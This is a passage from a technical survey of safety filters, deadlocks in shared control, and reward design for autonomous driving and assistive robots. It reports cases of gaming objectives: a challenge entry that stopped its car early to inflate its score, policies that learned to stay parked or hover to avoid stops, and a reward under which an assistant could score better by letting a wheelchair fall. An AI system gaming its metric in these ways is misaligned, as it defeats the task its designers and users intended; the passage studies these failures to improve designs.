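The point doesn't go around the disc because the filter's correction acts along the line from the disc's centre to the point, the direction in which $h$ changes fastest. The correction removes inward speed but never adds sideways speed. Moving along the edge would mean turning 90° from the command, and at that angle the smallest correction is a full stop.

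If the point approaches slightly off centre, it slides around the disc instead of stopping, because part of the command points along the edge and the filter doesn't change that part. Let $\varphi$ be the angle, seen from the centre of the disc, between the point and the spot where a head-on approach would end. At the edge, the point slides away from that spot at speed $\sin\varphi$, which is 0.5 at 30° and increases as the point moves round. If the point starts 0.1 to one side, it draws level with the centre of the disc about five seconds after braking begins, compared with 2.4 seconds without the disc. With an offset of 0.001, it takes about ten seconds.

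The chair therefore stops for good only when the rider steers at the exact centre of an obstacle, which rarely happens with a real joystick. But if the chair has barely moved for several seconds, the rider may well give up before it slides free.

### The condition for a resting point

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out where such resting points occur. They consider vehicles that move according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, so the input can act together with other forces, such as wind or gravity. Write $\tilde f(x)$ for the motion that the unfiltered command would produce. A point $x_*$ where this motion is not zero is a resting point of the filtered vehicle exactly when

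$$h(x_*) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde f(x_*) = \delta\, g(x_*)\, G(x_*)^{-1} g(x_*)^{\top} \nabla h(x_*) \quad \text{for some } \delta < 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ points away from the obstacle, in the direction in which $h$ rises fastest, and $G$ contains the weights the designer uses to measure corrections. The first condition places every resting point on the edge of the safe set. Under the second, the unfiltered motion there is exactly opposite to the push the filter can give. In the disc example, $g$ and $G$ drop out. At $(-1, 0)$ the gradient is $(-2, 0)$ and the command is $(1, 0)$, so the second condition holds with $\delta = -\tfrac{1}{2}$.

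The constant $\alpha$ does not appear in the second condition, and Mestres and colleagues show that the choice of $h$ doesn't matter either, as long as it describes the same safe set. In the disc example, raising $\alpha$ to 10 delays braking to a distance of 1.1, and lowering it to 0.1 starts braking at a distance of 20. Replacing $h$ with $|x| - 1$ starts braking at a distance of 2. The point comes to rest at the same spot in each case, so tuning the barrier function changes only how it gets there.

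The weights in $G$ do have an effect. If the designer measures corrections with

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the resting point moves 27° round the disc. It doesn't disappear, because for any fixed weights and any constant command there is one place on the circle where the two directions cancel.

### When a resting point attracts

The resting point on the disc is a *saddle*. A vehicle stops there only if its approach is exactly central and otherwise slides away, so a small disturbance is enough to free it. Other resting points are attracting, so nearby paths also end there and a small nudge doesn't free the vehicle.

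A person can make a resting point attracting by steering carefully. Suppose a rider follows a line on the floor that runs through the centre of the disc. The rider pushes forward at speed 1 and corrects a sideways error $y$ with a sideways speed of $-2y$. Along the edge of the disc, the chair's speed away from the head-on spot is now

$$\sin\varphi\,(1 - 2\cos\varphi),$$

which is negative whenever $\varphi$ is between 0° and 60°. The chair slides back to the head-on spot and stays there. Since the rider's corrections bring the chair close to the line before it meets the disc, almost every approach ends in a full stop. A rider who corrects half as much as the error, with a sideways speed of $-0.5y$, gets round.

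The careful rider's disc has three resting points, an attracting one in the middle and a saddle at 60° on either side. This fits a general result that Mestres and colleagues prove for a single obstacle of limited size on a flat surface. If the unfiltered commands would always reach a goal, and each resting point is either attracting or a saddle, there is exactly one more saddle than there are attracting points. There is always at least one resting point, so the best possible design of this kind of filter leaves a single saddle.

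The shape of the obstacle matters too. Mestres and colleagues describe a peanut-shaped obstacle with the goal behind its narrow waist. Vehicles that approach from the other side get stuck in the dent. Another example is a round room with no obstacles and the goal inside. The control rule steers the vehicle towards the goal along a wide curve. At one point on the wall, this curve points straight outwards, so the filter stops the vehicle there, and nearby paths end at the same point. In an example with a U-shaped obstacle and a vehicle with fewer controls, a stopping point that attracts nearby paths remains under every linear control rule that would reach the goal without the filter. They leave open whether a nonlinear rule could remove it.

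These results assume that the commands come from a fixed rule, but a person can notice that the chair has stopped and steer to one side. A deadlock in shared control therefore lasts only as long as the person keeps sending commands that the filter cancels. That can still be a long time for a rider who can't see the obstacle, or who has only a few switches and has to work out which one will free the chair.

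Filters can also fail without stopping the vehicle. Mestres and colleagues show that a large enough $\alpha$ rules out endless loops on a flat surface, but they give a three-dimensional example in which the vehicle circles forever on the surface of a ball, whatever $h$ and $\alpha$ are chosen. Choi and colleagues found that a filter can keep $h$ positive while other parts of the vehicle's state grow without limit.

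### Filters that check a whole path

A barrier function checks only the present rate of approach. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes a filter that instead predicts where each command would lead. Many times a second, the filter simulates the path that would follow if the person held each of about 10,000 evenly spaced inputs for a short time. It discards every input whose path becomes unsafe and executes the remaining input closest to the person's own.

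A filter that predicts $T$ seconds ahead can remove the deadlock at the disc. For a head-on approach from distance $r$, slowing down just enough to avoid a collision within that time takes a correction of $1 - (r-1)/T$, and turning just enough to miss the disc takes $1/r$. With a horizon of 4 seconds, the filter starts to slow the point at a distance of 5. At a distance of 4 the two corrections are equal, and from then on turning is the smaller one, so the filter steers the point about 14° to one side. With a horizon of one second or less, slowing down is the smaller correction all the way to the disc, and the point comes to rest there as before. In front of a very wide wall, the filter would need to turn the point by nearly 90°, so a longer horizon helps much less.

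Broad and colleagues point out that their filter assumes the person will keep sending nearly the same input. It therefore rejects some commands even when the person was about to change course and would have stayed safe. This could keep a driver out of any gap that takes two different inputs to get through.

Twenty people tested the filter by controlling a simulated balancing robot and a simulated racing car. Their only task was to keep the robot upright and the car on the road. With the filter, people stayed safe significantly more often and for longer. A run counted as safe if it reached the time limit of 20 or 30 seconds without a violation, so a filter that parked the car would have scored perfectly. The filter is unlikely to have done this, because the average correction in the car was only 0.07, on controls that run from 0 to 1 or −1 to 1, and participants strongly preferred having the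 filter and reported little frustration. Some of them deliberately drove at the limit to see whether the filter would save them.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to add a *progress constraint*, which requires a second function, such as the squared distance to the goal, to keep decreasing. But a vehicle sometimes has to move away from its goal to get round an obstacle, so the progress and safety constraints can conflict. Designers therefore usually allow violations of the progress constraint but penalize them.

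This compromise can produce resting points of its own. Mestres and colleagues note that designs with progress constraints can create them inside the safe set, away from any obstacle. An invented example shows how. A drone wants to reach position 0 in a steady wind that pushes it away at speed 1, so $\dot x = 1 + u$. The progress constraint asks $x^2/2$ to fall at a rate of at least $x^2/2$, with a permitted shortfall $\delta$, and the controller minimises $u^2/2 + \delta^2$. The best input then gives

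$$\dot x = \frac{1 - x^3}{1 + 2x^2},$$

so a drone that starts downwind of its goal comes to rest at $x = 1$, in open air. Going closer would reduce the shortfall but cost more effort than the reduction is worth. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) leaves progress constraints out of its analysis partly because they replace one set of resting points with another.

Xue and Figueroa (2025) point out in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* that a vehicle near a concave obstacle may still move back and forth or circle endlessly, even where a soft progress constraint removes the resting points at the edge. Their filter instead adds a constraint that guides the vehicle along the edge. It chooses between left and right by tracing several paths around the obstacle and taking the one that stays closest to the target. They prove that one version of this filter removes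 all resting points at the edge for single obstacles of any shape. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) combines the same kind of guidance with forecasts of moving obstacles.

Guidance works because it does not require the smallest correction. If the filter in the disc example had to move the point sideways at a speed of 0.5, it would execute (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 0), a correction of 1.12 rather than 1. The drawback is that the filter needs the target as an input. Without it, the chair would slide away round the edge of a round table when the rider tried to pull up to it to eat. Xue and Figueroa's proof also assumes that the unfiltered command never drops to zero before the vehicle reaches the target, which is false if the rider pauses to look around.

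Another approach is to retune the whole system. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, simulate many runs and adjust the controller, the correction weights and $\alpha$ to bring the vehicle closer to its goal. In their obstacle-avoidance experiments, this removed attracting resting points. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a controller that is safe and never triggers the filter. Neither method transfers well to shared control, where the controller is a person. Of the three things Chen and colleagues adjust, an assistant's designer can set only the weights and $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ does not affect where the resting points lie.

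An assistant can also wait for a deadlock and then break it. In *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), two small wheeled robots count as deadlocked when they keep similar headings for a set number of steps. The system then replaces their goal-seeking commands with an instruction to turn away from each other for 100 steps. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) adds a temporary escape velocity and uses the obstacle's bearing to pick the side, which an engineer picked by hand in an earlier version. With a person at the controls, this approach would work as long as the assistant could tell a deadlock from a deliberate stop. If it mistook a deliberate stop for a deadlock, it would steer the vehicle away from where the person wanted to be.

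Several vehicles can also block one another. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) covers robots that need the same space, such as a narrow corridor. The safety condition for two robots requires only that at least one of them stays out of the space, so two robots that both wait outside satisfy it forever. Combining the robots' conditions this way also gives a function with a kink, which an ordinary barrier filter can't use.

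More accurate modelling doesn't necessarily help. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) computes distances from the robot's true shape instead of treating it as a point. This revealed a new kind of resting point, caused by the combination of the robot's shape and its inability to move sideways. An approximation in the researchers' earlier work had hidden it.

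### People driving with a filter

User studies suggest that people often like filters, though the safety benefit varies. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, found that blending a person's command with a machine's can produce an unsafe command even when both are safe. They placed a barrier filter after the blend and tested it with people controlling a robot in virtual reality. Participants preferred the filtered assistance to controlling the robot alone and reported more trust and less interference. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) describes a similar test with a legged robot. Assistance reduced the operators' effort, but the improvement in safety was not statistically significant.

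The racing study by Oh and colleagues is larger and compares two filters directly. The first is the last-resort filter. The second, which they call the human-centred safety filter, uses the safety value as its barrier function. Let $Q(x,u)$ be the smallest margin that lies ahead if the car takes the input $u$ now and then does everything it can to stay safe. The filter solves

$$\min_u \; \|u - a_h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u) \ge \gamma V(x)$$

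with $\gamma = 0.7$, so a single step may use up at most 30% of the safety value. The filter checks the car 30 times a second, which means that the value can still halve in two steps. The fallback always satisfies the constraint, because its $Q$ equals $V$. Oh and colleagues learned $Q$ with a neural network over more than three weeks of simulated driving, and both filters used the same network.

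They picked $\gamma = 0.7$ by trying the filter themselves, then checked the choice with a driving program in place of a person. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's inputs more.

In practice, the filter tries 2,000 points on the straight line between the driver's input and the fallback's, and takes the passing point nearest the driver's input. Oh and colleagues limited the search to this line because searching all possible inputs exposed errors in the learned $Q$ and led to unsatisfactory safety.

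This shortcut makes the choice of fallback important. If the fallback in the disc example is to stop, every candidate is a slower version of the command straight ahead, and none slides along the edge. A point that arrives 30° off centre would stop, although the full search would let it slide at half speed, and the same happens all over the near side of the disc. The racing filter has more options because it steers as well as brakes, but a designer who copied the method with a fallback that only brakes would create many more places to get stuck.

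The study took place on a simulated Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel, pedals and one opponent. Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the human-centred filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with neither. All drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their group's filter or none, and another five minutes without help. In the middle session, they knew only that they might receive assistance. Arrows on the screen showed any change to their steering or pedals.

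The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305).

Although the human-centred filter intervened more often, drivers who used it felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and not significantly less in control than those with no filter. They also found the drive smoother than the last-resort group did and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Drivers with the last-resort filter reported feeling less in control than they had in their unassisted first session.

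The human-centred filter did not make driving less safe. Its group had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than the unassisted group. It also had fewer collisions than the other two groups and left the track less often than the last-resort group, but these differences were not significant. Lap times did not differ significantly either, although only the human-centred group averaged under three minutes in the middle session. With the filters off, both filter groups slowed down while the unassisted group kept improving. This difference was not significant, but Oh and colleagues take it as a possible sign that people had come to rely on the help.

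The lap times are some evidence that the filters did not hold drivers back. However, a racetrack is a mild test for deadlock, because the road ahead is nearly always open and few racing drivers keep pushing towards an obstacle once the car has stopped. The study also cut long stops short by ending the run and putting the car back on the track if it stood still for too long.

The same rule applied during training. Each run began with a parked car, which stays in the safe set while it doesn't move, so the network learns little about danger from it. Oh and colleagues therefore had another program drive the car for up to 25 seconds and then steer it towards danger before the learning started. Ending a run early saves time but doesn't penalize the network, because the margin measures only the distances to the track edge and the opponent. A fallback that parked the car clear of other traffic would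 still have received a good safety value.

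## Weighing standing still against crashing in the reward

A designer can discourage standing still by including movement in the reward. The designer can add reward for progress along a route or for arriving, or subtract reward for every moment the car idles. *DriveMind* (2025) shows that programs whose reward contained only a collision penalty learned to drive at close to zero speed.

Unlike a liveness requirement, a reward scores moving, waiting and crashing on one scale, so the weights determine which scores highest. If the penalty for crashing is too large, the car stays parked, but if it is too small, a car that is bound to crash can score better than one that never sets off.

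### Arriving, crashing halfway and staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, test a reward by comparing three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the completed trip best and the crash worst.

The next step is to ask how much risk the reward tolerates. Suppose a car that sets off arrives with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. If $G$ is the return of each trip, setting off and staying parked are equally good when

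$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{succ}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{succ}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

This value of $p$ is the *indifference point*. Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. At the indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ completed trips for each crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds half a route. For a route of length $\ell$, this gives

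$$\text{distance per crash} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\Big)\,\ell.$$

Suppose an invented reward on a 1 km route gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −90 for crashing. Driving and staying parked then score equally when the car arrives with probability $p = 90/100 = 0.9$. At that rate, the car completes nine trips per crash and drives another half kilometre on the tenth, which makes 9.5 km per crash. Driving scores better than staying parked only if the car crashes less often than this.

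### What the rewards of 2017 to 2020 tolerated

Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, writing to the authors for missing details. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed a comparison between crashing and staying parked, and seven of those nine gave crashing the higher return. Four of the nine appear below, with rounded returns.

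| Reward | Arrives | Crashes halfway | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator (2017) | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| A planner for city driving (2020) | 550 | 175 | −3,711 |
| Crossing a junction with a blocked view (2018) | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −31 | −2,342 | −120 |

The CARLA reward gives one point per metre, so a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route already has 500 points, and the crash subtracts only about 2. If a parked car gets no points, a reward of this kind ranks crashing halfway above parking whenever the points for half the route exceed the crash penalty. The main fault in the city planner's reward is instead its heavy penalty on a parked car for being below the desired speed.

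The last two rewards rank the trips correctly, but driving can score higher than standing still even when crashes are very frequent. Under the junction reward, it does so if the car averages more than 0.11 km per crash, and under the crowd reward the threshold is 1.02 km. (For the crowd reward, the review's appendix gives a crash return of −516, but only −2,342 fits its penalty formula and indifference point.) On Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than the crowd reward's threshold. None of the nine rewards set a threshold stricter than that teenager's crash rate.

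These figures assume particular route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. More importantly, the indifference point marks only where driving starts to score higher than parking, and training can produce a much safer driver than that. Even under the CARLA reward, a car with fewer crashes scores higher. The weights do harm when driving more safely means making less progress. Under that reward, cutting the risk of a halfway crash by one percentage point is worth about 5 points, so giving up more than 5 metres of progress to do it would lower the expected score.

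### Why a large crash penalty keeps a beginner parked

The obvious correction is to make crashes cost more. Suppose the designer of the invented reward wants driving to beat parking only above 500,000 km per crash. On a 1 km route this means 499,999.5 completed trips for each crash, and each of those trips earns 10 points. The return for a crash therefore has to be

$$G_{\text{crash}} = -10 \times 499{,}999.5 \approx -5{,}000{,}000.$$

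A program that has just begun to learn crashes far more often than this. Even if it completes 99% of its trips, setting off has an expected return of about −50,000, compared with 0 for staying parked, so staying parked is the right choice for a driver this bad. A good enough driver would still score higher than a parked car, so the reward is not the problem. But a car that never moves gets no practice, so the program may never learn to drive well.

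Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around this objection. The designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The table shows how much room the second method has, with 10 points for arriving and 0 for staying parked.

| Trips completed | Distance per crash | Crash penalty at which driving and parking tie |
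|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 km | 10 |
| 90% | 9.5 km | 90 |
| 99% | 99.5 km | 990 |
| 99.99% | 9,999.5 km | 99,990 |
| 99.9998% | about 500,000 km | about 5 million |

At each stage, the penalty has to stay below the figure in the last column. With a penalty of 50, a car that completes 90% of its trips averages 4 points per trip, so driving scores better than parking. If the designer raises the penalty to 500 too early, the same car averages −41 points and scores better by parking. Once it completes 99% of its trips, it averages 4.9 points with a penalty of 500.

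Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule but left testing it to future work. The final stages look hardest. A car that crashes once in 500,000 km gives the program almost no crashes to learn from, and when one comes, its loss of 5 million points outweighs everything else in the batch. An advantage of the schedule is that the lenient penalty is only temporary, so the finished policy is trained on the true one.

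### Later progress rewards

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that Roach, a popular driving reward from 2021, sometimes led cars to wait at green lights. Roach rewards a car for driving at the right speed, and at a red light the right speed is zero. Lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waited through a green light was soon rewarded again for standing still. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but they still slowed down as they approached them.

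When Jaeger and colleagues raised the number of examples in each training update from 256 to 1,024, cars trained with the Roach reward did not drive at all on many routes. A stationary car still earned reward for being in the right place and facing the right way. The benchmark's driving score, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 34 to 2.

Their own reward pays only for progress:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

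Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in step $t$. Each factor $p_t$ is normally 1 but drops lower while the car is breaking a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the run and subtracts a further $T = 1$. A car can earn at most 100 points, and it earns none while waiting. With the larger updates, training with this reward gave a score of 38, and with 30 times as much training data the score reached 64.

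The new reward still fails Knox and colleagues' first test, because a car that crashes halfway keeps 49 points while a parked car has 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small on purpose, so that a car early in training would not lose points by starting to drive. A crash mainly lowers the score because the car can no longer earn points for the rest of the route. That loss was enough to produce much safer driving than Roach's. On the benchmark's measure, collisions with vehicles fell from 2.42 to 0.36, and collisions with pedestrians from 0.45 to 0.01. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) similarly reports safe driving with a crash penalty of zero when the car receives no reward after a collision, although its reward also gives the car detailed guidance before a collision.

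Other recent rewards still favor driving over parking even when crashes are frequent. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and takes away 0.75 for a collision. The run continues after a collision, so a car that hits another and then arrives scores 0.25, which is better than staying parked. If a collision ended the run, driving would still score higher than parking above 1.25 route lengths per crash. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), arriving earns 25 points, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15. On those two terms alone, driving and parking score the same at 1.1 route lengths per crash.

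The flaw that Knox and colleagues described in 2021 is still common, but *CaRL* suggests that it harms training less than the drunk-teenager comparison implies. The flaw matters most when someone uses the reward to decide whether a car is fit to drive.

### Charging for idling

A charge for idling works without a reward for arriving, which makes it attractive for an assistant that doesn't know the destination. Suppose the car loses $c$ points for each step it stands still, a run lasts at most $N$ steps, and a crash costs $C$. If driving carries a crash risk of $q$, the charge has to satisfy

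$$qC < cN < C.$$

Below this range, the car earns the most reward by staying parked, and above it, a guaranteed crash carries a smaller penalty than waiting for the run to end. With $C = 100$, $N = 200$ and a good driver's crash risk of 0.001, $c$ can be between 0.0005 and 0.5. For a beginner who crashes nine times out of ten, the range shrinks to 0.45–0.5.

A charge inside the range can still make a car take risks rather than wait. At $c = 0.4$, waiting 50 steps for a gap in traffic loses the car 20 points, so it scores better by pulling out at once even if the risk of a crash is 19%. At $c = 0.001$, avoiding the same wait justifies a risk of only 0.05%. If the driver is competent, the designer should therefore choose a charge near the bottom of the range.

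*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) describes cars that crash because the penalties for a long wait add up to more than the penalty for a collision. It argues that adjusting the weights may help but does not fully solve the problem, because the reward penalises the collision but not the risky actions that lead up to it.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) uses a much larger penalty for idling. Its simulated car acts ten times a second and loses 3.5 points for each step of unnecessary idling. In a collision it loses 5 or 8.5 points, depending on what it hits, plus an amount that grows with the force of the impact. The car therefore loses more points for three steps of idling than for a light collision. A run ends after 200 steps without progress, by which time an idle car could have lost 700 points,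 compared with the 20 it gains for reaching the goal.

Without the word "unnecessary", this penalty would be absurd. A car that stops for an obstacle should not incur it, and even earns 2.75 points for braking. But the program must then tell necessary stops from unnecessary ones. If it misclassified a stop behind a broken-down lorry as unnecessary, the car would lose 35 points for one second of waiting, and might lose fewer by bumping into the lorry.

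The idling penalty also has to outweigh any rewards the car receives while stationary. Surmann and colleagues let passengers choose how much weight to give to comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness. The comfort reward starts at 1.2 points per step and falls when the speed or steering changes abruptly, so a parked car receives the full amount. Only the idling penalty makes parking a bad choice for a passenger who wants a smooth ride. The efficiency reward avoids this problem because it is multiplied by the car's speed, making it zero at a standstill. In their tests, average speed fell as the comfort weight rose but changed little as the efficiency weight rose. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which rewards a parked car more directly.

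Rewarding motion itself has a different weakness. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the robot's speed and turning rate to its reward to discourage freezing. The robot could earn this reward by shuttling back and forth, although a bonus of 500 for getting out strongly favors leaving. Rewarding distance gained and subtracting distance lost prevents this, but only if the designer knows which way the robot should go.

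With a person at the controls, an idling penalty could apply whenever the person commands motion and the vehicle stands still. Suppose the wheelchair is at the edge of the stage, each blocked step subtracts 0.4 points, and a fall subtracts 100. At ten steps a second, blocking the rider for 25 seconds loses as many points as the fall. An assistant that expects the rider to press the joystick for longer than that scores higher by letting the chair fall. To prevent this, the designer has to exempt stops where the rider has no safe way forward, so the reward must already include a test for trivial stops.

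### Stopping early to protect a score

A parked car earns nothing when the score is multiplied by progress, but a car can still gain by driving a short way and then stopping. This happened in the 2024 CARLA driving challenge. Its score was the percentage of the route completed times a factor that started at 1 and shrank with each infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that on long routes the factor shrank faster than the percentage grew. If each kilometre multiplies the factor by $I$ on average, the expected score after $d$ kilometres of a route of length $L$ is

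$$100\,\frac{d}{L}\,I^{\,d}, \quad \text{which is highest at} \quad d = -\frac{1}{\ln I}.$$

Their car had an estimated $I$ of 0.43, so it should have stopped after 1.18 km of routes that averaged more than 10 km. To allow for errors in the estimate, they made it stop after 1.5 km. On the public validation routes, stopping early reduced the share of the route the car covered from 69% to 11% but raised its average score from 0.96 to 5.10 points. The version that stopped early came second on one of the challenge's two tracks.

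Zimmerlin and colleagues recommended replacing $I^d$ with $I$, so that the score depends on how often the car commits infractions and rises steadily with distance. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that version 2.1 of the leaderboard has since changed its penalty formula to encourage cars to finish. The reward in *CaRL* avoids the problem because a lesser infraction reduces only the reward for progress made in that step.

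A score proportional to distance can still be the same for very different services. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both cover half the distance on average, but the researchers would prefer the one that cancels.

### Learning from emergency stops

Instead of choosing weights, a designer can have a supervisor press a stop button when the robot behaves unacceptably, so that the robot learns to avoid being stopped. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this often leaves the task unspecified. Only the best policy avoids all stops if the supervisor would stop every action except the best one, but if the supervisor only prevents one particular accident, a great many policies avoid it, including useless ones.

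They demonstrate this in Lunar Lander with a simulated supervisor that stops the spacecraft when it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method called RLIF, which learns only to avoid stops, kept the spacecraft away from the ground, so the supervisor never stopped it, but it never landed either.

Their own method, RIFT, starts from an existing policy $\pi_0$ that knows something about the task, for example one that imitates recorded flights. It maximises

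$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a stop and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of $\pi_0$. The weight $\omega$ is small, so avoiding stops comes first. Among policies that avoid them equally well, the second term favours those that act like $\pi_0$. With the same supervisor, RIFT learned to land.

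In another Lunar Lander test, the supervisor stopped the spacecraft whenever an action was much worse than the best one for the task. These stops give more information because pointless hovering can also trigger them. RLIF landed in 62% of runs and RIFT in 99%. When the stop came 32 steps late, as it might with a slow human supervisor, RLIF's success rate fell to 1% while RIFT's stayed at 99%. All the supervisors in the study were programs, so it is unclear how well the method would work with people, who may press the button out of impatience or fail to notice a robot that does nothing.

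RIFT can also improve on what it copies. When Pronovost and colleagues made the supervisor strict enough to stop even the expert, RIFT learned to approach more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt at landing.

The stops alone can't supply this extra information, though. When Pronovost and colleagues trained a starting policy only on the stops, it succeeded in nearly half of its runs, and RIFT barely changed that figure. They also prove that whenever at least two policies that avoid stops behave differently, any fixed rule for choosing among such policies will pick one that is not the best for at least one task.

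## Objectives based on the person's goal or range of action

Emergency stops show an assistant only what to avoid, but the person's inputs also give evidence of where they want to go. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot arm assistant that uses this evidence. It keeps a probability for each goal on a list, updates the probabilities whenever the person moves the joystick, and picks the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

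### Two goals and one push of the joystick

The method needs a model of how people steer. Javdani and colleagues assume that people mostly choose efficient inputs, so an input becomes exponentially less likely the more it adds to the cost of reaching the goal. Bayes' rule then turns each input into new probabilities:

$$p(u \mid x, g) \propto e^{-Q_g(x,u)}, \qquad p(g \mid u) = \frac{p(u \mid x, g)\, p(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(u \mid x, g')\, p(g')}$$

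Here $x$ is the robot's position, $u$ is the person's input, and $Q_g$ is the total cost of reaching goal $g$ after that input.

Suppose a wheelchair rider faces a desk 30° to the left and a bookcase 30° to the right, each 20 steps away and equally likely to be the goal. A push to the left adds nothing to the cost of reaching the desk but adds 2 to the cost of reaching the bookcase. A rider heading for the desk is therefore $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to make that push as a rider heading for the bookcase, and the probability that the desk is the goal rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A second push to the left raises it to 0.98. A push straight ahead suits both goals equally, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

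The assistant then minimises the average cost, weighted by these probabilities. A full solution would also plan for what later inputs might reveal, which takes too much computation. *Hindsight optimisation* avoids this by assuming that the goal becomes known at the next step. The assistant therefore never moves the person somewhere just to find out what they want.

In the experiments, each step had a fixed cost when the arm was far from its target, and the cost fell to zero as the arm reached it. If the fixed cost is 1 in the wheelchair example, one step of movement saves the following amounts on average.

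| Assistant's movement | No input yet | After one push left | After two pushes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Towards the desk | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standing still brings the chair no closer to either goal, and each step adds a penalty of 1. A chair that stands still for 100 steps accumulates a penalty of 100, compared with about 20 for the whole trip. The assistant also only needs a movement to be better on average across the goals, whereas IDA needs it to be better for all of them.

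The 2015 version adds a penalty for the squared difference between the executed command and the person's input. Javdani and colleagues later showed that this penalty makes the assistant execute the person's input plus its preferred movement, $u + a^*$. If the arm is halfway between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, so $a^*$ is zero and the assistant executes the person's input unchanged.

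This design can make it hard for the person to stay still. When the person lets go of the joystick, the robot keeps moving towards the goals by itself. A rider who pauses to look out of the window would keep moving unless "stay here" was on the list of goals.

### When the true goal is missing

Suppose the rider wants to back out of the room, but the list contains only the desk and the bookcase. Pulling straight back adds the same cost to both, so each keeps a probability of 0.5. The assistant still adds a forward push, since that helps reach both. If this push is as strong as the rider's pull, $u + a^* = 0$ and the chair stands still for as long as the rider keeps pulling.

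A slightly wrong goal can cause a similar conflict. In a later feeding experiment, Javdani and colleagues found that when the camera gave the wrong position for a piece of food, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot against the user's input. They suggest detecting such struggles and reducing the assistance.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the person's true goal is missing from the assistant's list of possible goals. A simulated person walked towards a goal square on a small grid, and an assistant could move blocks that were too heavy for the person. In the hardest layout, four blocks surrounded the person at the start. When the assistant chose between two possible goals and one was correct, the person always arrived. They arrived in 55% of trials when the true goal was missing, and in 50% when every square on the grid was listed as a possible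 goal.

In the failed trials, the assistant had put a block on top of the true goal. The person walked up to the block and waited beside it, so the assistant received no further evidence that its estimate was wrong.

### Faster work and less control

Javdani and colleagues compared their assistant with *blending*, which predicts a single goal and gives the assistant more control as its confidence in that goal grows. Ten people with experience in robotics used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished faster and moved the joystick less with the new assistant, but they felt significantly less in control. On average, they leaned towards blending, but the difference was not significant. One complained that the assistant had "a mind of its own".

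The joystick records may explain why opinions differed. Some of the people who liked the assistant let it do most of the task and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the assistant.

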